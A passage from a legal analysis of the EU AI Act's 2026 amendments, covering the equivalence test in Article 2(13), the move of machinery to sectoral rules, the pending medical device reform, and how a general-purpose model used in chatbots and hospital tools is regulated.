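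Elsewhere the legislators went further and treated compliance with one law as compliance with the other, as they largely did for quality management in banks. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of connected products, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the declaration of conformity covers them. The EU repeated this rule in the AI Act in 2026 to make it easier to find. The rule does not help makers of medical devices, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes their products.

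### The equivalence test in Article 2(13)

Article 2(13), also new in July 2026, is the only clause that could remove a substantive AI Act duty from a medical device while the MDR remains in Section A. Its effect depends heavily on its exact wording.

The clause covers high-risk systems "referred to in Article 6(1)", meaning those classified through the product route. It does not cover a recruitment program that is high-risk only because of Annex III. A triage program for emergency departments may be high-risk by both routes, and the clause does not specify whether a duty limited under the product route would still apply in full because of the program's use.

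The Commission may limit "specific requirements or obligations" in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The first range contains the seven substantive requirements. The second covers quality management, record keeping, corrective action, cooperation with authorities, and the duties of importers, distributors and others in the supply chain. Neither range includes conformity assessment, monitoring after sale, incident reporting or the deployer's duties in Article 26. If the Commission relaxed the design rules on human oversight for a device, a hospital would still have to assign a competent person to oversee it, possibly without the controls that person would need.

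The verb "limit" could mean narrowing a duty or removing it altogether. The clause requires the Commission to specify the "scope of the limitation", which suggests that it can limit a duty in part. The phrase "where and to the extent that" suggests the same. If the MDR matches only half of an AI Act duty, the Commission can limit only that half.

Two conditions then apply, joined by "and", so the Commission must satisfy both:

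- Under condition (a), a Section A law must lay down requirements that protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act duty in question.
- Under condition (b), the limitation must not reduce the overall level of protection that the AI Act provides.

Condition (a) refers to requirements in law. Guidance such as MDCG 2025-6 does not bind manufacturers, and ISO 14971 is voluntary, so neither should count by itself. The condition concerns the level of protection rather than the wording, so a sectoral law that uses a quite different method can qualify if the result is at least as protective.

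#### What does "or" mean?

The most important ambiguity in condition (a) is the "or" in "health, safety or fundamental rights". On a loose reading, the sectoral law need only protect one of the three equally well. The Commission could then drop a duty to look for discrimination because the MDR protects patients' health. On a strict reading, the sectoral law must protect every interest behind the duty equally well, and "or" is there only because some duties do not protect all three.

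Supporters of the loose reading can point out that Parliament and the Council could have written "and". They can add that product laws contain little on fundamental rights, so under the strict reading the clause might almost never apply, even though the amendment was meant to reduce burdens.

The strict reading is still more convincing. Article 9(2) of the AI Act requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", and no one would read that "or" as letting providers pick one and ignore the others. Condition (a) also compares the sectoral law with "the requirement or obligation concerned", and a law that covers only part of what a duty protects does not match that duty. The clause would still have a use under this reading, because the Commission can limit part of a duty and can limit procedural duties that have little to do with the kind of harm.

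The word "overall" in condition (b) is also ambiguous. It might let the Commission offset weaker protection of rights with stronger protection of health, as long as total protection did not fall. But the European Union omits "overall" in its recitals, where it states that the level of protection must not be reduced. A court would have to read both "or" and "overall" loosely before the Commission could remove a rights duty that no other law replaces.

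Lex superior, the principle that a higher-ranking law prevails, favours the reading that keeps fundamental rights protected, because the Charter ranks above the AI Act. The Commission would also be acting through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. Such an act can change or supplement only the non-essential elements of a law. Protecting fundamental rights is one of the AI Act's stated purposes, so it would be hard to call it non-essential. A delegated act based on a looser reading could well fail in court.

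#### The deadline

Makers cannot apply the equivalence test themselves. Under Article 2(13), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that specify the systems, the duties, the conditions and the scope of each limitation. Until it does, every duty applies in full from August 2028, even where the MDR plainly offers the same protection. It is unclear what the Commission must do if it finds no equivalence, because duties "may" be limited but the Commission "shall" adopt acts.

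Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another three. If the Commission adopted an act on the last permitted day and one of them used the extension, the act could not enter into force before February 2028. Makers would then have about six months before the high-risk duties began, which is little time for a company that needs to redesign its testing.

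As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft delegated act. Its guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law, including how to apply Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) of the Act, are due by 1 August 2027, one day before the deadline for the delegated acts. The May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk classification do not settle when two duties are equivalent. The consultation on that draft was to run until 23 June, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

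### Applying the test to medical devices

The MDR is a good test of the clause because it is strict about patients' health and has few rules on their other rights. The table shows how the strict reading might affect three AI Act requirements and one procedural duty.

| AI Act duty | Equivalent for health and safety? | Equivalent for fundamental rights? | A limitation that might pass |
|---|---|---|---|
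| Risk management (Article 9) | Plausible, depending on how benefits count | No | Leave health risks to the MDR and keep the duty for rights |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Doubtful for data about patients | No, for data about patients | Exempt parts whose data do not concern people |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Plausible for some devices | Not where the overseer could notice unequal treatment | Adapt the stop function for surgery |
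| Keeping documentation (Article 18) | Yes | Yes, if the file still covers the AI Act | Apply only the MDR's retention period |

#### Risk management

The AI Act and the MDR have much the same process for managing risks to health and safety, so the Commission could reasonably leave a device's health risks to the MDR and apply Article 9 of the AI Act only to risks to fundamental rights. The AI Act already divides incident reporting for medical devices this way.

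The dispute over benefits complicates even this modest step. If Teichmann is right that Article 9 allows a maker to weigh benefits, the MDR is equivalent and the Commission can limit the duty, but little would change. If Ebers is right that it does not, limiting the duty would matter a great deal, but the MDR would accept risks that Article 9 rejects and so fail condition (a). The Commission could therefore limit the duty only where doing so would change little. A possible response is to argue that a device which prevents more illness than it causes protects health better, so the MDR's test offers a higher level of protection.

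The MDR's requirements are not equivalent to Article 9's on fundamental rights. If the Commission used the clause to disapply Article 9 completely because the MDR is strict about missed cancers, no safety law would require the skin-cancer app's maker to check before sale whether the app rejects more photographs of dark skin.

#### Data governance

Article 10 of the AI Act adds to the MDR by regulating the data that go into the model. The closest rules in the MDR concern results. Point 17.2 of Annex I requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, including verification and validation, and makers must support their claims with clinical evidence.

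The data rule adds some protection for health as well as for equal treatment. When a clinical test is large and varied, it is reasonable to argue that inputs do not matter if the finished device works. But a test with ten cancers in dark skin cannot reliably show whether an app works for that group, and a check of the training images might reveal that the app had hardly any examples to learn from. The joint guidance on representative data cannot close the gap because it is not law.

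Checking an infusion pump's motor data for bias would probably protect nobody, so the MDR's safety and performance requirements may well give equivalent protection. Article 2(13) allows the Commission to specify the systems concerned, so the Commission could exempt such components from the bias checks while keeping the checks for diagnostic software. A single exemption for all medical devices would be simpler, but it would also cover the products for which the checks matter most.

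#### Human oversight

Under point 5 of Annex I, the MDR requires manufacturers to reduce the risks of user error, taking account of the user's training and the conditions of use. It has no general rule that a person must be able to override the device. The duty to reduce these risks may be enough for some devices if the only aim is to protect the patient. For the surgical robot, a delegated act could expressly allow the machine to finish a critical step before it stops, which would give manufacturers more certainty than Article 14 does.

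Oversight can also protect people from unequal treatment, even when it causes no medical harm. For example, a triage program might give lower priority to patients who describe their symptoms in a second language. A nurse who understands the ranking and can change it may notice the pattern and correct it. Article 14 includes risks to fundamental rights among those that oversight should reduce. The MDR's rule on user error does not cover this case, because a nurse who accepts the ranking is using the program as its maker intended.

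#### Procedural duties

Equivalence is easiest to show for duties that do not depend on the kind of harm, such as the duty to keep documentation for ten years. Under the MDR, the period runs from the sale of the last device and is fifteen years for implants, so the MDR is at least as protective as the AI Act on this point. The rules for importers and distributors are also similar in many respects.

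Limiting these duties would meet both conditions fairly easily, but it would save makers less than they might hope, since they can already use one set of documents and one quality system. They would save more if the AI Act's checks for bias and other rights harms were dropped, but equivalence is hardest to establish for those checks because the MDR has no real counterpart to them.

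## What is gained and lost when AI duties move into a sector's own law?

Manufacturers gain a single set of rules that can fit their products more closely, but the AI duties no longer apply automatically. For products in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act will apply from August 2028 without further action by the Commission. Machinery moved to Section B in July 2026, so makers of forklifts and factory robots will have corresponding duties only once the Commission writes them into the Machinery Regulation.

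Moving AI duties from Section A to Section B changes who suffers if the Commission acts late. Under Section A, the Commission can limit duties that sectoral law already covers, and manufacturers bear the cost of a delay. A delay under Section B instead puts workers and other people near the machines at risk.

### What the Commission must add to machinery law

EU law requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the essential health and safety requirements for machines. The additions must reflect the relevant requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, and in Articles 17 (quality management), 19 (keeping logs), 72 (monitoring after sale) and 73 (incident reporting). The Commission must also take the AI Act's objectives into account and ensure a consistent level of protection. The delegated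 acts must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties begin for Section A products.

To be sure of meeting that date, the Commission would have to send the delegated act to Parliament and the Council by about the start of April 2028, because each has two months to object and either can extend the period by another two. They can reject the text but cannot amend it. If either rejected it that summer, machinery would have no new AI requirements in August. By contrast, if either objected to a delegated act under the equivalence test, the AI Act's duties would continue to apply in full.

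Sector-specific rules can still be better. A factory robot might use one AI system to predict wear from vibrations and another to detect people on camera. Checking the vibration data for bias would probably be pointless, as with the infusion pump's motor data, so the Commission could require that check only for the camera images. It could also use terms that machine makers already know, and a maker would find all its design requirements in one annex.

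### Can a health and safety requirement protect fundamental rights?

The Commission may add only "health and safety requirements" to the Machinery Regulation, yet these must reflect AI Act duties that also protect fundamental rights. It is unclear how much of the protection for rights these requirements can preserve.

Suppose the robot's camera system has two faults. In poor light, it detects workers with darker skin less reliably, so the robot may hit them. It also makes the robot stop unnecessarily whenever a worker in a wheelchair is nearby, so she finishes fewer tasks and loses a bonus. If the robot were a Section A product, its maker would have to consider both faults under Articles 9 and 10 of the AI Act. The first is plainly a health and safety matter, but the second injures nobody, so the maker may not have to look for it under machinery law.

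There are good arguments for reading the Commission's task narrowly. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation is about health and safety, and the Commission has to reflect only the "relevant" AI Act requirements. A ban on discrimination would arguably also give machinery law a new purpose, which a delegated act cannot do. But the Commission has to take into account the AI Act's objectives, which include protecting fundamental rights, and it must respect the EU Charter whenever it makes rules. Protection that ignored discrimination would be hard to call consistent with the AI Act.

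Article 10 of the AI Act covers biases in training data that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The practical result may depend on whether the Commission copies all three or keeps only health and safety. Even the shorter version would help with rights to some extent. A maker that has to check whether its images represent the people who will work near the robot may well notice the problem with wheelchairs while looking for dangerous errors, but it would have no duty to fix it.

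Some AI in factories stays under the AI Act regardless. Annex III lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, and Article 2(2) limits the Act only for systems that are high-risk by the product route. If the robot's maker also sold its camera system to rank workers by speed, the Act's high-risk duties would apply directly to that use from December 2027.

### Which duties the transfer leaves out

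The Commission's instructions for machinery cover most of a provider's main duties, but omit several duties of others and some of the AI Act's supporting rules. The table compares machinery with Section A products and with aviation, where the Commission has a weaker obligation.

| AI Act rule | Section A products | Machinery | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, data, documentation, logging, instructions, oversight and accuracy (Articles 9 to 15) | Directly applicable from August 2028 | Commission must reflect the relevant requirements | Commission must take them into account |
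| Quality management and keeping logs (Articles 17 and 19) | Directly applicable from August 2028 | Commission must reflect them | Not mentioned |
| Monitoring after sale and incident reporting (Articles 72 and 73) | Directly applicable | Commission must reflect them | Not mentioned |
| Help from suppliers of AI components (Article 25) | Directly applicable from August 2028 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
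| Duties of deployers (Article 26) | Directly applicable from August 2028 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Permission to use sensitive data to detect bias (Article 4a) | Available | Apparently unavailable | Apparently unavailable |

Other rules may still apply where an AI duty is "not mentioned". Machinery law has its own rules for importers and distributors, and aviation law has its own rules on reporting incidents, but these do not necessarily cover the same harms as the AI duties.

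The missing deployer duties matter most at work. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation sets design requirements for machines, so a duty on employers fits awkwardly there. Occupational safety law partly makes up for the missing duty by requiring employers to consult workers about the safety effects of new equipment.

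The loss of Article 4a could even create a contradiction that the AI Act avoids. The article makes an exception to the GDPR for testing with sensitive data, but Article 2(2) does not apply it to Section B products. If the Commission requires robot makers to look for bias, they may have that duty without the exception. They could still ask volunteers for explicit consent or use data that are not sensitive, such as height. It is doubtful that the Commission could create a new exception in a list of health and safety requirements.

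Enforcement changes too. Article 77 of the AI Act helps authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documentation about high-risk systems through market surveillance authorities. It does not apply to Section B products either, so an equality body that received a complaint about the robot would have to rely on its powers under other law.

In one respect, makers of machinery could be worse off than makers of Section A products. The AI Act's exemption for models already on sale in August 2028 postpones only that Act's own duties. Under EU product law, the rules for each unit normally depend on when the maker sells it. Unless the Commission includes a similar exemption in its delegated act, a forklift maker might have to redesign its existing models, while a lift maker in the same position could go on selling its own unchanged.

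### The forklift that failed to brake

Trade unions argue that the transfer leaves workers without protection in the meantime. Writing on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift with an AI system that detects imminent collisions and applies the emergency brake. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system does not recognise them, and the driver has to brake instead. Because the forklift kept no record, nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

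Ståhl and Romani say that removing machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements has left it in a "two-year limbo". They are right that the driver has no AI Act protection today, but the gap until August 2028 comes from a postponement, not from the move to Section B. The July 2026 amendment also delayed the high-risk duties for all Annex I products by a year, from August 2027, so the driver would have had no protection before August 2028 under Section A either.

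Their criticism is much stronger for the period after that date. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the logging duty would have applied to new forklift models whether or not the Commission was ready, provided that the braking system was high-risk. Now the duty depends on a delegated act, which the Commission must adopt by a legal deadline. But the European standardisation bodies missed two deadlines for AI standards, and the amendment has no provision applying the AI Act to machinery if the Commission is late. Such a provision would have removed most of the danger while still letting the Commission write rules for the sector.

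Ståhl and Romani also write that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. That is true of Article 10's rules on training data, but the Machinery Regulation does have some rules on control systems with self-evolving behaviour, including a requirement that they can record data on safety-related decisions. A forklift whose software learns from data might therefore have to keep part of the record that is missing in the example. However, if its model no longer changes after sale, it is debatable whether its behaviour is "self-evolving".

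#### The interim rule on standards

Parliament and the Council included a temporary rule to help manufacturers. Until machinery law has its own harmonised standards or common specifications for AI, a manufacturer can follow those adopted under the AI Act, and authorities will then presume that its high-risk AI system meets the machinery requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems".

This rule saves manufacturers from waiting for a second set of standards. It cannot protect the forklift driver by itself, because a presumption of conformity only helps a manufacturer prove that it meets a requirement, and most of the relevant requirements do not exist yet. Ståhl and Romani likewise write that standards "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee".

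Most of the standards do not exist yet either, so as of December 2026 the interim rule has almost no standards or requirements to connect. It could become quite useful in 2028 if the standards on risk, data and oversight are ready by then, because they should also cover risks to fundamental rights. A forklift maker that followed them in full would then do more than a narrow delegated act required.

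### How aviation handles the same problem

In aviation, the Commission has more freedom. The AI Act already required it to take the high-risk requirements into account when adopting certain rules under the EU's civil aviation regulation, and in July 2026 the EU extended this obligation to seven more articles of that regulation. The obligation concerns AI systems that are safety components, and it sets no deadline or required level of protection. The recitals add that the Commission should respect the technical character of aviation and not interfere with the sector's existing authorities and assessment procedures.

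Taking a requirement into account means considering it properly, which is a weaker duty than reflecting it. For example, the Commission could consider the rule on human oversight and still decide that a pilot should not be able to switch off a certain system during landing. It could probably leave out a requirement entirely if it had good reasons.

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which prepares technical rules for the sector, began work on this before the amendment. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal on AI, which contained technical guidance on trustworthy AI based on the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Such guidance helps companies show that a system is safe, but it is weaker than a legal requirement.

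There is a reasonable case for trusting aviation with this freedom, because authorities examine the design of a passenger aircraft in detail before it can fly, and independent investigators study serious accidents. Their job is to find faults that endanger passengers, including faults in AI systems. They have less reason to look for harms to rights, so even excellent aviation rules could miss them. Suppose a cockpit camera that monitors pilots for fatigue raises more false alarms for pilots with a certain eye shape. When the airline stands down a rested pilot after a false alarm, the flight is no less safe, but some pilots lose work because of their ethnic origin.

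### How medical devices stayed in Section A

The Commission proposed two different solutions for medical devices within a month. *Simplification or Back to Square One?* (2026), an analysis from the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School's centre for health law, traces them to different departments. In November 2025, the department for digital policy proposed the Digital Omnibus, which became the July 2026 amendment. The Omnibus made the AI Act easier to apply but kept medical devices under the high-risk requirements. In December, the health department proposed moving the devices to Section B as part of its revision of the MDR.

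Parliament then tried to make the move through the Digital Omnibus, voting in March 2026 to take medical devices out of Section A. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, published by the device industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, defended the vote. According to MedTech Europe, Parliament had kept the requirements on oversight, transparency, robustness, data and logging, and only wanted to apply them through the MDR.

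Three legal scholars disagreed with MedTech Europe in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a brief they addressed to members of Parliament that month. They argued that the safeguards would depend on future delegated acts and standards, with no guarantee of their timing or scope. Part of the disagreement arose because MedTech Europe described what the rules were meant to contain, while the scholars described what would bind a manufacturer if nobody wrote those rules. The scholars were right on the second point, and machinery law now has the same weakness.

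The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) also opposed the move. In *European Doctors call on the EU to maintain medical devices* (2026), it warned that losing safeguards such as human oversight could erode doctors' trust and slow the adoption of AI. This is a useful reply to the argument that fewer rules always mean faster innovation, although it is a prediction rather than a finding.

Talks between Parliament and the Council failed in April. Both sides were under pressure because, without a new law before 2 August 2026, some of the original high-risk duties would have started that day without the standards to support them. They reached a deal early on 7 May. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the deal exempted industrial AI after sustained pressure from Germany, but did not exempt medical devices. The association called this "not the outcome MedTech Europe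 sought".

If that account is right, bargaining at least partly explains why the two sectors are treated differently. The recitals of the final law support this to some extent. In them, Parliament and the Council justify the new treatment of machinery by its specific nature and by possible overlaps, but medical devices are also specific and their makers also complain about overlaps. Parliament and the Council do not make the possible argument that devices need stricter treatment because patients are more vulnerable and biased medical data are a well-known problem.

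### The pending revision would move them after all

The health department's proposal, COM(2025) 1023, is still before Parliament and the Council. Osborne Clarke explains that it would move the MDR and its sister law on laboratory tests to Section B, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to these products. The proposal resembles the machinery transfer but gives patients a weaker guarantee. For machinery, the Commission must adopt AI requirements by a fixed date and follow a list of what they must reflect. For medical devices, the Petrie-Flom Center reports, the Commission would have the power to bring back some of the requirements later. As of March 2026, it had not proposed any acts to do so.

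If the skin-cancer app is new, Section A will require its maker to examine the training images for bias from August 2028. Under the proposal, the maker would have to do so only if the Commission restored that duty. The MDR would still require adequate clinical evidence, but the same proposal would loosen the rules on that evidence. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) explain in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* that manufacturers could rely on scientific studies without peer review and could more often show safety and performance without clinical data, for instance through computer simulation. They see this as helpful for some AI devices but question whether the evidence would be robust enough for the riskier ones. Patients with darker skin could therefore lose a direct check for bias while the clinical evidence rules, which check for it indirectly,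 became weaker.

Hospitals would have fewer duties as well. Health Action International points out that the MDR deals mainly with manufacturers, while the AI Act also requires hospitals, as deployers, to monitor high-risk systems and use them properly. A program that is safe when sold can become unsafe when a hospital uses it on different patients or its staff stop questioning the results. National medical law and professional rules would still apply, but they differ between countries.

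#### A high-risk label without high-risk duties

In a 2026 review, Hannah van Kolfschooten, Barry Solaiman and Daria Onitiu, who also wrote the Health Action International brief, argue that under the reforms medical AI would keep its high-risk label but lose most of the duties that give the label meaning.

This accurately describes what Section B does at first. It already fits machinery, since the robot's camera system can be high-risk under Article 6(1) without any of Articles 9 to 15 applying to it. It does not currently fit medical devices, because the May deal kept the duties in place, but it would fit them again if the MDR revision passed in its original form. Even without those duties, the high-risk label would have some use, since in machinery law it determines which AI systems the Commission's new requirements must cover. Separating the label from the duties does no harm if those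 requirements are complete and arrive on time, but it is a serious problem if they never arrive.

#### What the sector's own law could do better

Moving the rules also has some advantages. The proposed revision would put plans for later software changes into the MDR itself. Makers now have only the joint guidance on such plans, which is not binding. Freyer and colleagues welcome this change but note that the plans would cover only changes a maker can foresee, which often excludes the most innovative systems. The proposal would also require the authorities for medical devices and AI to cooperate in market surveillance.

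Parliament and the Council could make both improvements without moving anything to Section B. The move's distinctive advantage is that a single law would set the requirements for a device. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, conclude that the move could reduce double regulation structurally, and they consider the equivalence test a more selective remedy.

### How much would manufacturers save?

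DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, estimates that complying with the AI Act costs up to €600,000. For a small company with a single product, that could decide whether it launches the product in Europe. But the figure is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to the typical cost. DIGITALEUROPE also made the estimate before any company had gone through the high-risk procedure for a regulated product, and its members would benefit from lighter rules.

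A move to Section B would save a company less than the full cost of complying with the AI Act. Suppose, using an invented split, that a maker spends €450,000 of the full €600,000 on better data, testing and logging, and €150,000 on work that repeats what the MDR already requires. If the Commission later wrote equivalent AI requirements into the MDR, the maker would still need to spend the €450,000 and could save at most €150,000. Some of that saving is available under Section A too, because the maker can already merge its paperwork. Much larger savings would be possible only if the Commission left out some of the AI requirements, which would weaken protection for patients.

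Most of the evidence of harm to industry concerns the MDR. Freyer and colleagues cite reports that manufacturers have cancelled or delayed new products, stopped selling existing ones and considered leaving the EU market. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so they cannot have caused these problems directly. Companies may have changed their plans because they expected the duties, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the burden comes from that expectation.

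Section B could also create problems. The Petrie-Flom Center warns that later delegated acts could bring requirements back abruptly and force makers to redesign their products. Meanwhile, companies that have already invested in reducing bias might have to compete with others that do only the minimum. A supplier that sells to several sectors will also face different rules for the same component. If its camera module detects people both in lift doorways and in front of forklifts, the AI Act will apply directly to the lift, while the forklift will be subject to whatever requirements the Commission writes into machinery law. Health Action International similarly argues that the move would shift complexity into several sectoral laws without removing it.

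Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the reform from the opposite side. She thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the July 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real", because they mainly delayed those requirements. Her criticism of the changes is largely convincing for medical devices, whose makers face the same requirements a year later unless the equivalence test brings some relief. It is less convincing for machinery, where the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly. If Raposo is right that the requirements themselves are excessive, copying them faithfully into each sector's law would not help much. Legislators would have to decide which requirements to reduce, and say so openly.

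### The committee vote of December 2026

The dispute has continued in the MDR revision. In September, the TÜV-Verband, which represents technical inspection companies in Germany, warned health ministers against a "sector exit" of medical devices from the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Some of these companies are notified bodies. They earn money from the assessments they defend, and manufacturers would save money from the changes they want. But the inspection companies also examine products before sale that nobody else outside the manufacturer sees, so their safety warnings deserve attention.

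Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported on 3 December 2026 that Parliament's public health committee had adopted its position on the revision that day. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reported that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The TÜV-Verband warned in response that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. These accounts suggest that the move to Section B survived in some form. They do not show whether the committee turned the Commission's power to restore AI requirements into an obligation with a deadline, a change that would matter more to patients than the choice of section.

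The full Parliament does not appear to have voted by 5 December. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced a December vote, but this may have been the committee vote. Parliament and the Council would then still have to agree on a common text.

Until they do, the maker of the skin-cancer app has to prepare for several outcomes. If the proposal fails, Articles 9 to 15 will apply in August 2028, subject to any limits the Commission sets under the equivalence test. If it passes unchanged, the equivalence test will no longer help, because it covers only laws in Section A, and the maker's AI duties will depend on acts that the Commission may never adopt. The Commission has to finish its work on the equivalence test by August 2027, possibly before anyone knows whether medical devices will stay in Section A.

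## What happens when a general-purpose model is used in a regulated sector?

The MDR and the AI Act's high-risk rules both cover a diagnostic tool that a company builds for hospitals on a large language model. Usually neither covers a general chatbot running on the same model, even when a patient describes symptoms to it and gets the same answer the diagnostic tool would give.

Medical device law covers products that their makers intend for a medical purpose, whatever else the products can do. The AI Act, as the European Parliament's research service summarises it, regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Wrong medical advice from a chatbot to one person can fall outside both device law and the rules for general-purpose models, because the chatbot's provider has declared no medical purpose and the harm is too small to count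 as a risk of the model.

### Intended purpose and capability

Article 3 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The MDR's definition is very similar. Most of a safety assessment depends on that purpose, and the AI Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve it. The maker of an infusion pump, for example, can test whether the pump delivers the right dose because that is its declared purpose.

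A general-purpose model has no single intended use to test. Its developer can measure how well it answers medical exam questions, but cannot test it for every illness, language and clinic in which someone might later use it. A notified body can test a hospital tool built on the model for the tool's declared purpose, but it has no reason to examine what else the model can do.

### Which medical harms count as a systemic risk?

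The AI Act's strictest duties for models apply only to those with systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) has three parts:

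- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the products and services that depend on the model.

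Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pain that he probably has indigestion, and he dies of a heart attack. His death alone has no significant impact on the EU market. The error is also not specific to the most advanced models.

The same error is harder to classify when it happens many times. When OpenAI launched its consumer service ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If the chatbot wrongly reassured one in 100,000 of them about a serious illness (an invented rate), that would be about 2,300 people a week. This could well be a foreseeable harm to public health that spreads at scale. But the definition leaves room for a provider to argue that the danger comes from the model's mistakes, and that more capable models make fewer of them. It also leaves room for a regulator to reply that people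 rely on advanced models for medical questions because the models are so capable.

### How the Code of Practice treats medical advice

The main guide to these duties is the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that providers must always assess. These are loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so wrong medical advice is not included.

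Providers must also identify other systemic risks, including those to public health. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), examples include major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. A provider could count dangerous medical advice on a mass scale as one of these risks. If it did not, it could defend the omission by pointing out that all these examples concern much larger events than one patient's misdiagnosis.

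The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers providers of models with systemic risk and does not cover AI systems. But signatories accept that their assessments should include the software into which others may integrate the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. Because companies can be expected to build symptom checkers, a model provider should consider them in general, though the Code does not make the provider responsible for checking that a particular one is safe.

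The Code also assigns responsibility for systemic risk within the model company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of its commitment on this, explains that providers must allocate four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The commitment does not divide responsibility between the model company and the maker of a hospital tool.

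The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could still learn of a single death. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, which include the death of one person. That report alone would not oblige the provider to treat wrong medical advice as a systemic risk and reduce it.

### One model in three products

Suppose a company, Alder, develops a model and runs a general chatbot on it. Alder also offers a consumer health service where people upload their test results and ask what they mean. Another company, Birch, uses Alder's model in a tool that reads patients' records and suggests diagnoses to hospital doctors.

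| | General chatbot | Consumer health service | Hospital tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | Alder | Alder | Alder |
| Provider of the AI system | Alder | Alder | Birch |
| Medical device? | Usually not | Depends on its intended purpose | Yes |
| High-risk by the product route? | Usually not | If it is a device in class IIa or above | Yes |
| AI Act supervisor of the system | AI Office | AI Office, or a national authority if it is a device | National authority |

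#### The general chatbot

Alder has the duties of a model provider and must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. Device law does not normally apply. *Doctor Chatbot* (Hauglid and Mahler, 2023), an early analysis of how the MDR and the proposed AI Act would fit together, concluded that ChatGPT was not a medical device because it served a general purpose. Data protection and consumer law still apply. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, injured users can claim compensation for defective software, but only after the harm has happened.

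#### The consumer health service

If Alder described this service as a way to find out whether you have diabetes, it would be a diagnostic device, probably in class IIa or above, and so a high-risk AI system. Describing it as a way to prepare for a doctor's appointment might keep it outside device law, though that is doubtful if the service interprets a particular person's blood tests. Hauglid and Mahler discuss a CJEU judgment, *Snitem*, under which software that only stores, transmits or searches medical data is not a device. They infer that even a little interpretation could make it one.

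OpenAI has faced this choice with ChatGPT Health. At launch, it said the service was designed to support medical care and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and it did not offer the service in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

#### The hospital tool

Birch is the manufacturer under the MDR and the provider under the AI Act, so it must show that its tool meets both laws. It can test the tool on patient records from several hospitals and check any data it uses to adapt the model. But Article 10 also covers training data, and Birch did not choose the text on which Alder trained the model. Adapting the model would not usually make Birch a model provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, that generally happens only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

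If Alder replaces the model behind the tool in an update, the tool may suggest different diagnoses even though Birch has changed nothing. Birch would then probably need a new assessment, as the maker of the skin-cancer app would after retraining it. Birch therefore needs a contract that requires Alder to keep a tested version available and give notice of changes.

### What can the hospital tool's maker get from the model company?

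Article 53 already gives Birch a right to the information it needs to build the model into its tool, as the law firm Kennedys explains. But this information is about the model in general, and Birch needs evidence about one medical use.

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. For Birch, this might include known weaknesses in the model's medical answers and the chance to test new versions before they replace the old one.

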